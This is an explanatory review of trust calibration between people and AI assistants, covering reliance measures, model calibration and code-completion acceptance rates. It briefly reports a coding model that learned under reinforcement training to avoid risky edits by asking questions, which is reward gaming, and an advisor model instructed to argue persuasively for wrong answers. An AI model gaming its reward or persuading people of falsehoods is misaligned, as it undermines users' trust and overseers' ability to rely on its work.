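# Trust Calibration Between People and AI Assistants: Acceptance of Suggestions and Consistency Across Sessions

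## What trust, reliance and calibration mean

Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts or relies on an AI assistant and how reliable the assistant is. The person has to judge how far to rely on the assistant with each suggestion. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 24 undergraduates answered a reasoning question correctly, but without much confidence, and then discussed it with an AI advisor that had been right about the four questions they discussed before. This time the advisor argued for the wrong answer, and 96% of the students switched to it.

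The experiment made switching easy. The researchers chose the question each student felt least sure about and instructed the model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, to argue as persuasively as it could for its assigned answer, true or false. Although the students had read a warning that the advisor might be wrong, switching was reasonable, because an advisor with four right answers out of four looks like a better guide than a hunch. They judged its record correctly, but the record misled them about this question. Much of this field's vocabulary exists to distinguish judging an advisor's record from judging its advice in a particular case.

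### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The standard definitions come from research on autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or human agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the observable behaviour of using a suggestion or letting the assistant act. Trustworthiness is how well the assistant actually performs and behaves, whatever anyone believes about it.

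Lee and See separate attitude from behaviour using a psychological model by Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent people from acting on their intentions. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Similarly, a programmer may trust her coding assistant but not rely on it for a two-line function, because describing the function would take longer than writing it.

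People can also rely on AI without trusting it much. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science about where they went for help. One called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway, saying, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." The same students thought well of their teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, but they do show that people can rely on AI because it is available and private, even when they trust it little. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people looking for health information, cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty significantly affect how much people rely on an AI system but not how much they trust it.

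A person can also trust a good assistant for a bad reason. If she trusts it because it writes fluently, she will trust an unreliable assistant that writes equally fluently just as much. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) cites a stricter requirement from the automation literature that trust counts as calibrated only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers usually test this by changing how trustworthy the system is and observing whether reliance changes accordingly. Because the test measures behaviour, its results apply to attitudes only to the extent that attitudes and behaviour change together.

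### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong suggestions, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley used the older terms "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting it. They attributed disuse largely to false alarms, because after enough of them people stop responding to real ones. The newer terms are less likely to be misunderstood in writing about AI, where "misuse" now usually means deliberate harm.

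Lee and See give an example of each. The navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

Over-reliance stems from what psychologists call automation bias, a tendency to favour an automated system's output and discount contrary information, even when that information is correct. It produces errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. People's reports of their own reliance can also be inaccurate. In one study, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine shut it down, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would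 not.

By contrast, algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. People also tend to be less forgiving of an algorithm's mistakes than of a human's. Other experiments have found algorithm appreciation, a preference for advice from algorithms, and current chatbots seem to benefit from it, at least on factual and reasoning questions. When Jones and colleagues compared AI advisors with human ones, participants followed the AI's advice 83% of the time and the human's 65%. Neither tendency is a fixed trait. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) link over-reliance to a belief that the system is superior, and under-reliance to people's confidence that they can decide without advice.

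Raees and Papangelis report a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. This standard is hard to meet. Suppose an assistant is right nine times in ten and its errors look exactly like its correct answers. A user with no better knowledge of her own does best by accepting every suggestion, yet one in ten of those acceptances counts as over-reliance.

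Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, raise a similar objection to the definition, which judges reliance by outcomes. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the same information, and define over-reliance as following the AI more often than this ideal would. They count only cases in which the person's own judgement differs from the AI's recommendation, because when the two agree, nobody can tell whether the person followed the AI. The objection is a good one when the question is whether a person reasoned well, but judging by outcomes is simpler, and the outcome is what matters to a patient who received the wrong dose.

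### Two senses of calibration

"Calibration" has two meanings here. Model calibration is how closely the confidence a model states or computes matches how often it is right. Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust or reliance matches the assistant's reliability. A model can be well calibrated while its users are not, because they may never see its confidence or may ignore it.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. They took the probability a model assigned internally to its own answer, showed people the answer with an explanation but without that number, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In the example they use to explain the method, the model's confidence is 0.46, the reader's is 0.95, and the answer is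 wrong. Across their experiments, people who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. The models tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, are now old, but the same gap can occur wherever readers are given a confident tone instead of a probability.

For the model's side there is a standard measure. A model is perfectly calibrated if, of all the answers to which it gives a confidence of 0.8, exactly 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made wide use of a summary of the departures from this ideal, the expected calibration error (ECE), which they credit to Naeini and colleagues. The calculation sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

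$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins, $|B_m|$ the number of answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence. Zero is perfect. Suppose an assistant attaches a confidence to each of 100 suggestions and someone checks them all:

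| Stated confidence | Suggestions | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.69 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.70–0.89 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.90–1.00 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The ECE is 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.16 = 0.13. The assistant is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two. Its average confidence (0.84) exceeds its overall accuracy (0.75) by only 0.09, because the underconfidence cancels part of the overconfidence. ECE prevents this cancellation by taking the absolute value of the gap in each bin.

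Language models are more often overconfident than underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that overconfidence grew as tasks got harder. On one easier task, where an answer counted as right if it fell within 20 years of the true value, models were underconfident, stating 80.5% confidence but answering correctly 92.0% of the time. Greater accuracy also does not guarantee better calibration. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

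### Being right on average and being right case by case

A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence scores don't help people decide which answers to use. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but it lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

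A model's stated confidence can also be poorly calibrated but still help rank problems by how likely the model is to solve them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve, and then try to resolve them. Over the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, its average stated chance of success was 0.617, but it resolved only nine, or about 10%. The ECE was 0.513, which is very poor, yet the AUROC was 0.714. The model resolved two of the 42 conjectures it rated between 0.50 and 0.59, and three of the eight it rated between 0.80 and 0.89. A mathematician should not take these probabilities at face value, but could reasonably start with the conjectures the model rated highest.

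Discrimination of that quality is of limited use for removing errors. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. Withholding its less confident answers to cut the error rate to 5% also discarded 52% of the correct ones. They estimate that this loss becomes negligible only at an AUROC of about 0.95 or more, well above the values they found reported for questions that depend on factual knowledge. Similarly, a cautious user who discards every suggestion that looks doubtful will accept fewer wrong suggestions but also reject many more right ones.

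People's reliance on an assistant can also match its reliability overall without matching it on individual suggestions. Suppose an assistant is right on 80 of 100 suggestions. A careful user accepts those 80 and declines the rest. A careless user also accepts 80 but picks them at random, so on average she accepts 64 right suggestions and 16 wrong ones, and declines 16 that were right. Both users have an acceptance rate (accepted suggestions divided by suggestions shown) of 80%, which matches the assistant's overall reliability.

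Guo, Wu and colleagues separate what such users lose by following the AI too often or too rarely from what they lose by following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. If the signs of a bad suggestion were visible, the careless user's whole loss is discrimination loss. She needs a way to spot bad suggestions, and telling her how accurate the assistant is would not help. An overall rate cannot show whether people follow the AI in the right cases, which is why there are finer measures such as relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which track whether people switch to right answers and keep them.

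### Sessions, and trust that outlasts them

A session is one continuous conversation or working period. During a session, the model can draw on earlier messages. The next session starts without them unless the product has stored some of that context as memory. The person keeps her impressions either way, so she brings the trust she formed in one session to an assistant that may have no record of that session.

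She then needs trust with what Lee and See call high specificity, meaning that it follows the capability of a particular function at a particular time. Trust with low specificity reflects one general impression of the system. A morning of good help with spreadsheets is weak evidence about the assistant's help with tax law. It is weaker evidence than it seems even about spreadsheets if the good answers depended on files and corrections that the new session lacks. The provider may also have replaced the model in the meantime. OpenAI has since deprecated GPT-4.5, the advisor in the students' experiment, so whatever its users had learned about its strengths became a guess about some other model.

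Those students had the easier version of the problem, because all five of their conversations took place in a single context, with the same model and the same kind of question. Even so, the fifth answer could be false after four true ones. Part of the reason is chance, since an assistant that is right only 70% of the time will answer four independent questions in a row correctly about one time in four. The risk was greater in the experiment because the researchers had decided in advance what the advisor would argue. A good record makes it safer to rely on the next answer, provided the conditions that produced the record still hold, and a user opening a new session often cannot check whether they do.

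## What acceptance rates measure

Companies that make coding assistants can observe reliance directly, because the editor logs what each programmer does with each suggestion. They usually summarise those logs as an acceptance rate. The rate takes almost no effort to collect, and at least one company trains its model to raise it. But it counts only the keypress that accepts a suggestion, so it can include code that is wrong or that the programmer deletes seconds later.

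### What can happen to a suggestion

Suppose a programmer pauses in the middle of a line, and the editor shows the assistant's prediction of the rest in grey after her cursor. If she presses Tab, the grey text becomes part of her file, and she can then keep, edit or delete it. She might instead type the suggestion out herself. She can dismiss it by pressing Escape or typing something else.

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, sort these outcomes into five kinds: accepting with Tab, typing the suggestion out ("slow accept"), accepting then modifying, accepting then deleting, and ignoring. Their acceptance rate counts only the first two, so a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer presses Tab and immediately changes a character.

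JetBrains, which makes programming editors, uses a looser rule. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) counts any press of Tab as an acceptance, whatever the programmer does next. The company also tracks a cancel rate, the share of shown suggestions that the programmer dismisses by pressing Escape, clicking the mouse or moving the cursor. Continuing to type doesn't count as cancelling, because an explicit dismissal is more likely to mean the suggestion was annoying. The company's main measure of quality is the ratio of completed code, the number of characters that completion inserted divided by the total number written.

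The two rules for counting acceptances can give very different figures. In the classroom experiment for which Hutchison's team built their logging tool, the average student accepted 17.1 suggestions with Tab, typed out 1.3, accepted and modified 17.7, accepted and deleted 0.6, and ignored 36.3. These add up to 73 suggestions, assuming none was counted twice. Under the researchers' rule, the students accepted 25% of them. Counting every press of Tab, as JetBrains does, gives 48%.

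A graded measure avoids having to choose. Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*, use the preserved ratio, which compares the suggestion $s$ with the code $c$ that ends up in its place:

$$\text{preserved ratio} = 1 - \frac{L(s,c)}{\max(|s|,|c|)}$$

Here $L(s,c)$ is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, and $|s|$ and $|c|$ are the lengths of the two texts. The ratio is 1 for an unchanged suggestion. If a programmer makes 10 single-character edits to a 40-character suggestion without lengthening it, the ratio is 1 − 10/40 = 0.75.

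The preserved ratio measures how much of a suggestion's text the programmer kept, which can differ a good deal from how much of the suggestion was right. Correcting `count--` to `count++` makes a counter go up instead of down, but in a 40-character line it leaves a ratio of 0.95. Renaming every variable in a correct suggestion may give a far lower ratio. Koohestani and colleagues add that developers sometimes discard correct code because they have thought of something better, and sometimes accept incorrect code and fix it later.

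### Dividing by what?

Even with one definition of acceptance, the acceptance rate depends on the denominator. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed published counts, which come from an early version of GitHub Copilot. An "opportunity" is a moment when the software determined that a suggestion might be appropriate. The counts are averages per user over four weeks, for 2,047 users, and the percentages are calculated from them.

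| Stage | Average count | Share of opportunities | Share of shown | Share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 13,085 | 100% | – | – |
| Shown | 1,872 | 14% | 100% | – |
| Accepted | 504 | 4% | 27% | 100% |
| Mostly unchanged after 10 minutes | 382 | 3% | 20% | 76% |
| Entirely unchanged after 10 minutes | 241 | 2% | 13% | 48% |

The same programmers accepted 27% or 4% of suggestions, and kept 76%, 48% or 13% of them, all correct figures that differ depending on how the rates are calculated. JetBrains' figures vary in the same way. De Moor and colleagues report that editors displayed 31% of the suggestions the model generated and that programmers accepted 31% of the ones displayed, or about 10% of everything generated.

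Acceptance rates also depend on whether researchers pool all suggestions or average each person's rate. Pooling gives heavy users more weight. The choice made little difference for Copilot (27% against 26%), but it could matter much more in the classroom experiment. The standard deviation of Tab acceptances there was 31.0, almost twice the mean, so a few students probably accounted for a large share of them.

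Ziegler's team then matched the logs with a survey, which is partly why acceptance rates are taken seriously. Users rated their agreement with 12 statements such as "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot." Of all the usage measures, acceptance rate correlated best with the average score. The share of accepted suggestions that remained unchanged after ten minutes did not correlate with the score. The researchers had expected a stronger correlation there, and concluded that a rough template may help a programmer as much as a correct but obvious line.

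The correlation between acceptance rate and how productive people felt was 0.24, so acceptance rate accounts for about 6% of the variation. De Moor and colleagues later cited this as a strong correlation, but it is not strong. How productive people feel is also a weak measure of how productive they are. De Moor and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

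### What predicts acceptance

Acceptance may depend more on the history of the developer and project than on the quality of the suggestion. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined about 66,000 logged suggestions to 113 developers at a large technology company. A suggestion's length, similarity to the preceding code, and generation time did not distinguish accepted suggestions from rejected ones. Accepted suggestions tended to go to developers who had accepted a larger share over the previous week, to projects where acceptance was already common, and to people who received suggestions less often.

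Jiang's team then trained a small neural network to predict acceptance before the editor displayed the suggestion. It was right 97.3% of the time. Developers rejected roughly nine in ten suggestions in the test data, so always predicting rejection would have scored about 90%. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, the network was still right 92.2% of the time, even though it had almost no information about the suggestions themselves. Two inputs mattered far more than the others. Removing the developer's past acceptance ratio lowered accuracy on the first test by 6.5 points, and removing the editor version lowered it by 7.4.

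Developers accepted more suggestions in older versions of the editor. The company would not disclose which model produced which suggestion, but it confirmed that newer versions tended to use newer models. It attributes the difference to programming libraries having changed while the model's training data had not. Nobody tested this explanation, and much else can change in six months. Whatever the cause, a rate measured on one release may not hold for the next.

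The importance of past acceptance is harder to interpret. A developer who accepts many suggestions may trust the assistant more than her colleagues do, or she may write the kind of routine code that it gets right. Her high rate could therefore reflect over-reliance or good judgement, and the logs look the same in both cases. The results also don't show that quality is unimportant. As Jiang's team point out, the most important factor is probably whether the suggestion matches what the developer was about to write, and no log contains that information when the suggestion is displayed.

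Acceptance rates depend partly on who is programming. In the Copilot data, American users accepted 21.2% of suggestions during weekday working hours and 23.5% at weekends. Ziegler and colleagues found that people who normally programmed on weekdays accepted fewer suggestions when they worked at a weekend. The weekend rate was therefore higher largely because different people were programming, perhaps on easier personal projects, rather than because people are less careful when relaxed.

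### Does the model's confidence predict acceptance?

Code-completion systems often use the model's own confidence to choose what to display. Koohestani and colleagues tested whether that confidence, once corrected, matches what developers accept. Their study covers 24.8 million suggestions from JetBrains' Mellum model, shown to developers writing Java, Python or Kotlin on 759,983 devices between January and July 2025. The developers accepted 26% of the suggestions.

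A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each. The researchers measured the model's confidence in a whole suggestion as the geometric mean of those probabilities. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the confidence is the cube root of their product, or 0.69.

To build the correction, they hid passages in about 20,000 pieces of existing code, had the model fill them in, and scored each attempt by its preserved ratio against the hidden original. They then fitted a logistic curve that converts raw confidence into an expected score, a method called Platt scaling. They applied the curve to the logs and compared the expected scores with what developers had accepted.

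They judged the result by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for accepted, 0 for not). A forecaster who knows nothing except the overall rate, and so always forecasts 26%, scores 0.26 × 0.74, or about 0.192. The Brier skill score is the proportion by which a method improves on that forecaster:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score of the method}}{\text{Brier score of the average rate}}$$

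| Forecast | Expected calibration error | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.301 | −0.558 |
| General correction | 0.092 | −0.015 |
| Correction for each person | 0.066 | +0.020 |
| Correction for each person and project | 0.068 | +0.013 |

The general correction removed most of the model's overconfidence but predicted acceptance slightly worse than the average rate did. A rising logistic curve can improve calibration without improving discrimination because it changes the confidence values but keeps them in the same order. If accepted and rejected suggestions had similar confidence before the correction, they still do afterwards. Separate curves for each language gave no consistent improvement. The researchers suggest that token probabilities may reflect whether code is well formed or correct, while developers accept it for other reasons. Another difficulty is that the curve was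 fitted to predict resemblance to hidden code rather than whether a developer would press Tab.

The personal corrections started from the general one, then adjusted to each developer's acceptances and rejections. They helped the most active users most, with a skill of 0.024 against 0.009 for the least active. Corrections for each combination of person and project made predictions worse where there was little data (a skill of −0.040). Even the best of these gains reduced squared error by only about 2% compared with predicting the average rate. That gain also varied so much between developers (mean 0.020, standard deviation 0.107) that many were probably no better off.

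Confidence may still be useful for judging whether code is correct. Koohestani and colleagues' negative result concerns acceptance, and they note that earlier studies reported higher skill when the outcome was whether the code passed its tests. This is another sign that acceptance and correctness are different.

The second half of the study covered how an editor should display reliability. Three professional designers sketched options, five developers discussed them in interviews, and 153 developers answered a survey about two mock-ups. One put a yellow signal beside an ordinary completion, with a note that appeared when the developer pointed at it. The other highlighted doubtful lines in yellow within a longer block of generated code. Developers gave both designs a median usefulness rating of 3 out of 5. Asked to choose, 51% preferred the highlighted block, 37% preferred the signal beside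 the completion, and 11.5% wanted neither.

Koohestani's team recommend colours over numbers on this evidence. But both mock-ups used colour, so the survey didn't compare colours with percentages. The preference comes from the interviews, where the five developers wanted reasons more than scores of any kind and wanted to set the warning threshold themselves. Participants saw only still images, so the study also did not test whether a yellow line would change which suggestions people accept.

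### Seeded errors

Researchers can rarely tell from ordinary logs which suggestions were wrong. They can address this with seeded errors, which are suggestions they have made wrong on purpose so that they know the right response in advance. In the students' reasoning experiment, the advisor was instructed to argue for a false answer, which served as a seeded error in conversation.

Hutchison and colleagues did this with Clover, a coding assistant that looked and behaved like Copilot and suggested one line at a time from Google's Gemini 3. Fifty-five students in an introductory Java course had an hour to solve a standard exercise with it. Clover occasionally showed an "attention check", a line that contradicted what the student was evidently trying to do, such as `count--` where the program needed `count++`. Students failed the check if they accepted the line, and passed if they ignored it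 or immediately changed or deleted it. The researchers didn't tell the students about the checks, since a warning would have made them more careful than usual.

Students who accepted more suggestions with Tab tended to fail more of the checks, with a strong rank correlation of 0.73 (Spearman's rho, which runs from −1 to 1). Those who looked at suggestions for longer tended to fail somewhat fewer (−0.26). But the number of the exercise's 26 tests that a student's program passed was almost unrelated to the rate of Tab acceptance (−0.10) and only weakly related to failing checks (−0.17).

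Much of the 0.73 correlation between Tab rates and failure rates on the checks follows almost by arithmetic, because students fail a check by pressing Tab. This makes it weaker evidence that frequent accepters are careless than it seems. If two students never read the suggestions, and one pressed Tab on 60% of them and the other on 15%, the first would on average fail 60% of the checks and the second 15%. Across a class of such students, the correlation would be high even though all of them were equally inattentive. The checks also count among the suggestions shown, so each failed check raises the student's Tab rate too.

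Telling attention from habit requires comparing how often the same person accepts ordinary suggestions and suggestions seeded with errors. A student who accepts 60% of ordinary suggestions and 20% of seeded ones is noticing many of the errors. Another who accepts 15% of both notices none, although she fails fewer checks because she accepts fewer seeded suggestions. This comparison is a step towards measures that use correctness, but Hutchison and colleagues report failure rates without it.

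Accepting wrong suggestions may still do harm, even though it was only weakly linked to test results. A student who accepts `count--` may run the program, see a test fail and correct the line. The exercise also gave little scope for partial success, as 22 students passed every test and many of the others wrote programs that did not compile. A study of one exercise in one class could easily miss a modest relationship.

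Seeding has its own limits. The planted errors followed a fixed design and may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own mistakes. Clover's ordinary suggestions could also be wrong, and nobody marked those. The method requires deceiving people, too. A university ethics board can approve that for an hour's exercise, but it would be hard to justify in software about to be released.

### Tuning a product to raise acceptance

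Ziegler and colleagues warned in 2022 that a company could raise its acceptance rate without helping anyone, for example by cutting each suggestion in two and offering the halves one after the other. If programmers accept 30 of 100 whole suggestions, they would accept both halves of those 30 and reject the first half of the other 70. They would then have accepted 60 of 130 pieces, so the rate would rise from 30% to 46% for the same code.

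Companies mostly raise acceptance rates by showing fewer suggestions. JetBrains tested a filter that hides suggestions a programmer seems unlikely to accept. Acceptance rates were 33% to 48% higher than for users without the filter, depending on the language, but the share of code written by the assistant was 10% to 14% lower. With only 640 users across three languages, that fall was not statistically significant. A test of a related model on about 3,500 users found smaller but significant changes in the same directions, with acceptance rising by 2.7% and the share of code written by the assistant falling by 2.4%. De Moor and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between giving programmers fewer suggestions to dismiss and having the assistant write more of their code.

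*Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) reports a larger jump in acceptance rate, from 18.4% to 34.2%, after a filter began blocking some requests based on typing speed, pauses and similar signals. The developer's recent acceptance of suggestions was the filter's strongest predictor. The 34.2% leaves out the 768 requests that the filter blocked. Developers accepted 486 suggestions out of 2,190 total requests, or 22%, so the gain over all requests was about 4 points instead of 16.

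Filtering probably accounts for only part of that gain. In advance testing, the filter removed 41.6% of the suggestions that developers went on to reject and 3.5% of those they accepted. Removing suggestions at those rates would raise the original 18.4% acceptance rate to about 27%. The remaining 7 points may have come from people paying more attention once suggestions were rarer. The study also compared one period with a later one and had only nine regular users, so changes in their work could have affected the rate.

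Timing can have an even larger effect. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025), the same team first displayed suggestions after every keystroke, then after a fixed pause of around a second, then after a pause that adapted to recent acceptance. The acceptance rate rose from 4.9% to 15.4% to 18.6%, while the number of accepted suggestions went from 267 to 189 to 192. The periods differed in length, so the counts don't establish whether people got more or less help, but most of the rise in the rate came from showing fewer suggestions. At least some of the suggestions that disappeared had only interrupted people. Developers dismissed 8.3% of suggestions within 0.3 seconds in the first period, too fast to have read them, and only 0.3% in the third.

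Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains acceptance into the model itself. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one she rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

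so the model does best by offering a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28) gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had far fewer to reject. That is a real improvement for someone trying to concentrate. It is no evidence that the code got better.

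Rewarding acceptance makes trust calibration difficult because a wrong line that looks right receives the same reward as a correct one, 0.75, if the user accepts it. Training therefore favours whatever people accept, including errors they miss. A filter that relies on past acceptance would also show more suggestions to people who already accept most of them and fewer to sceptics, who would then have less chance to find out whether the assistant has improved.

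Rewarding later outcomes helps only partly. Cursor trains Composer, its model for larger coding tasks, using signals such as whether an edit stays in the code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that after this training, edits persisted 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. But at one point the model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The share of responses containing an edit began to fall sharply. The team noticed because they were monitoring that share separately, and they changed the reward.

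## Measuring whether people accept the right suggestions

Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, 80 of them right, and Ana, Ben and Carla each accept 80. Ana, like the careful user described earlier, accepts only right suggestions. Ben, like the careless user, accepts 64 right and 16 wrong. Carla accepts 60 right and all 20 wrong. Their acceptance rates are identical, but anyone who knows which suggestions were right can tell the three users apart.

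### Hit rates, false alarms and sensitivity

The hit rate is the share of right suggestions that a person accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong suggestions that they accept.

| Person | Right accepted (of 80) | Wrong accepted (of 20) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.48 |
| Ben | 64 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Carla | 60 | 20 | 0.75 | 1.00 | −1.32 |

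Ben accepts right and wrong suggestions at the same rate, so his choices contain no information about which suggestions are right. Carla does worse than chance because every suggestion she turns down is right. That could happen if the assistant's wrong suggestions read more smoothly than its right ones.

The last column is d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory. Psychologists use the theory to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, and here the signal is a right suggestion. Each suggestion gives the person some impression of its quality. Right suggestions give a better impression on average, but both kinds vary, and the theory's simplest version assumes that both follow bell curves of equal width. The person accepts whenever her impression passes a threshold. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply this model to people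 who take advice from AI, using two standard formulas:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate, and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the two bell curves in standard deviations. The response bias, $c$, gives the position of the threshold, and is negative if the person tends to accept suggestions and positive if she tends to reject them.

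Rates of exactly 0 or 1, which are common in short tests, make $z$ infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, recommends the usual correction of adding one half to each count and one to each total. Ana's hit rate becomes 80.5/81, or 0.994, and her d′ is large but finite. Ben's d′ becomes 0.04 instead of exactly 0. Another measure, A′, which *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses for recommender systems, doesn't assume bell curves and needs no correction here. A′ is 1 for Ana, 0.5 (chance) for Ben and 0.19 for Carla.

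The same formula applies to seeded errors. If the ordinary suggestions are all correct, the student who accepts 60% of them and 20% of the seeded errors has a d′ of about 1.1. The student who accepts 15% of both has a d′ of 0.

The best threshold for accepting a suggestion varies by task because it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a wrong suggestion does nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, a person should accept only when she thinks the suggestion is more than 90% likely to be right. *Measuring the Human Contribution* treats over-reliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. The paper uses errors, rather than right suggestions, as the signal, so a hit is correcting an error and a false alarm is changing a true statement. This leaves d′ the same and reverses the sign of the bias.

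The paper also warns against scoring only the errors that people catch, because a person who rejected everything would get full marks. It recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the planted errors and scoring both, so that indiscriminate doubt lowers a person's score.

### Asking for an answer before and after the advice

Hit rates don't measure whether the advice made a difference. A doctor who has already spotted a tumour and then reads that the AI found it too "accepts" correct advice without relying on it. To measure reliance, researchers need to know what the person would have answered without the advice.

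Most studies have people answer a question, see the AI's answer, and then answer again. This judge-advisor design, in which the person is the "judge" and the AI is the "advisor", began in research on advice between people. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on people's overestimates of their own competence, uses several measures that this design makes possible. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer.

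For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final} - \text{initial}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{initial}|}$$

If a person first estimates 100, sees advice of 160 and settles on 130, she has moved half the distance to the advice, so the weight is 0.5. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review inverts this fraction, which would give her a weight of 2.

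None of these measures takes account of whether the advice was right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two that do:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases where she switched to the right answer}}{\text{cases where she was wrong at first and the AI was right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where she kept the right answer}}{\text{cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong}}$$

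Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) both run from 0 to 1. They exclude every case in which the person and the AI agreed at first. They also exclude the rare case in which both start wrong and the person ends up right, which Schemmer and colleagues regard as collaboration more than reliance.

### A worked example

Suppose Dana answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and then sees what an AI chose. She always keeps her answer when the AI agrees with her.

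| Who is right at first | Cases | What Dana does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | Keeps her answer | 50 |
| Only Dana | 10 | Holds firm in 4, switches in 6 | 4 |
| Only the AI | 30 | Switches in 24, holds firm in 6 | 24 |
| Neither | 10 | Keeps the shared wrong answer | 0 |

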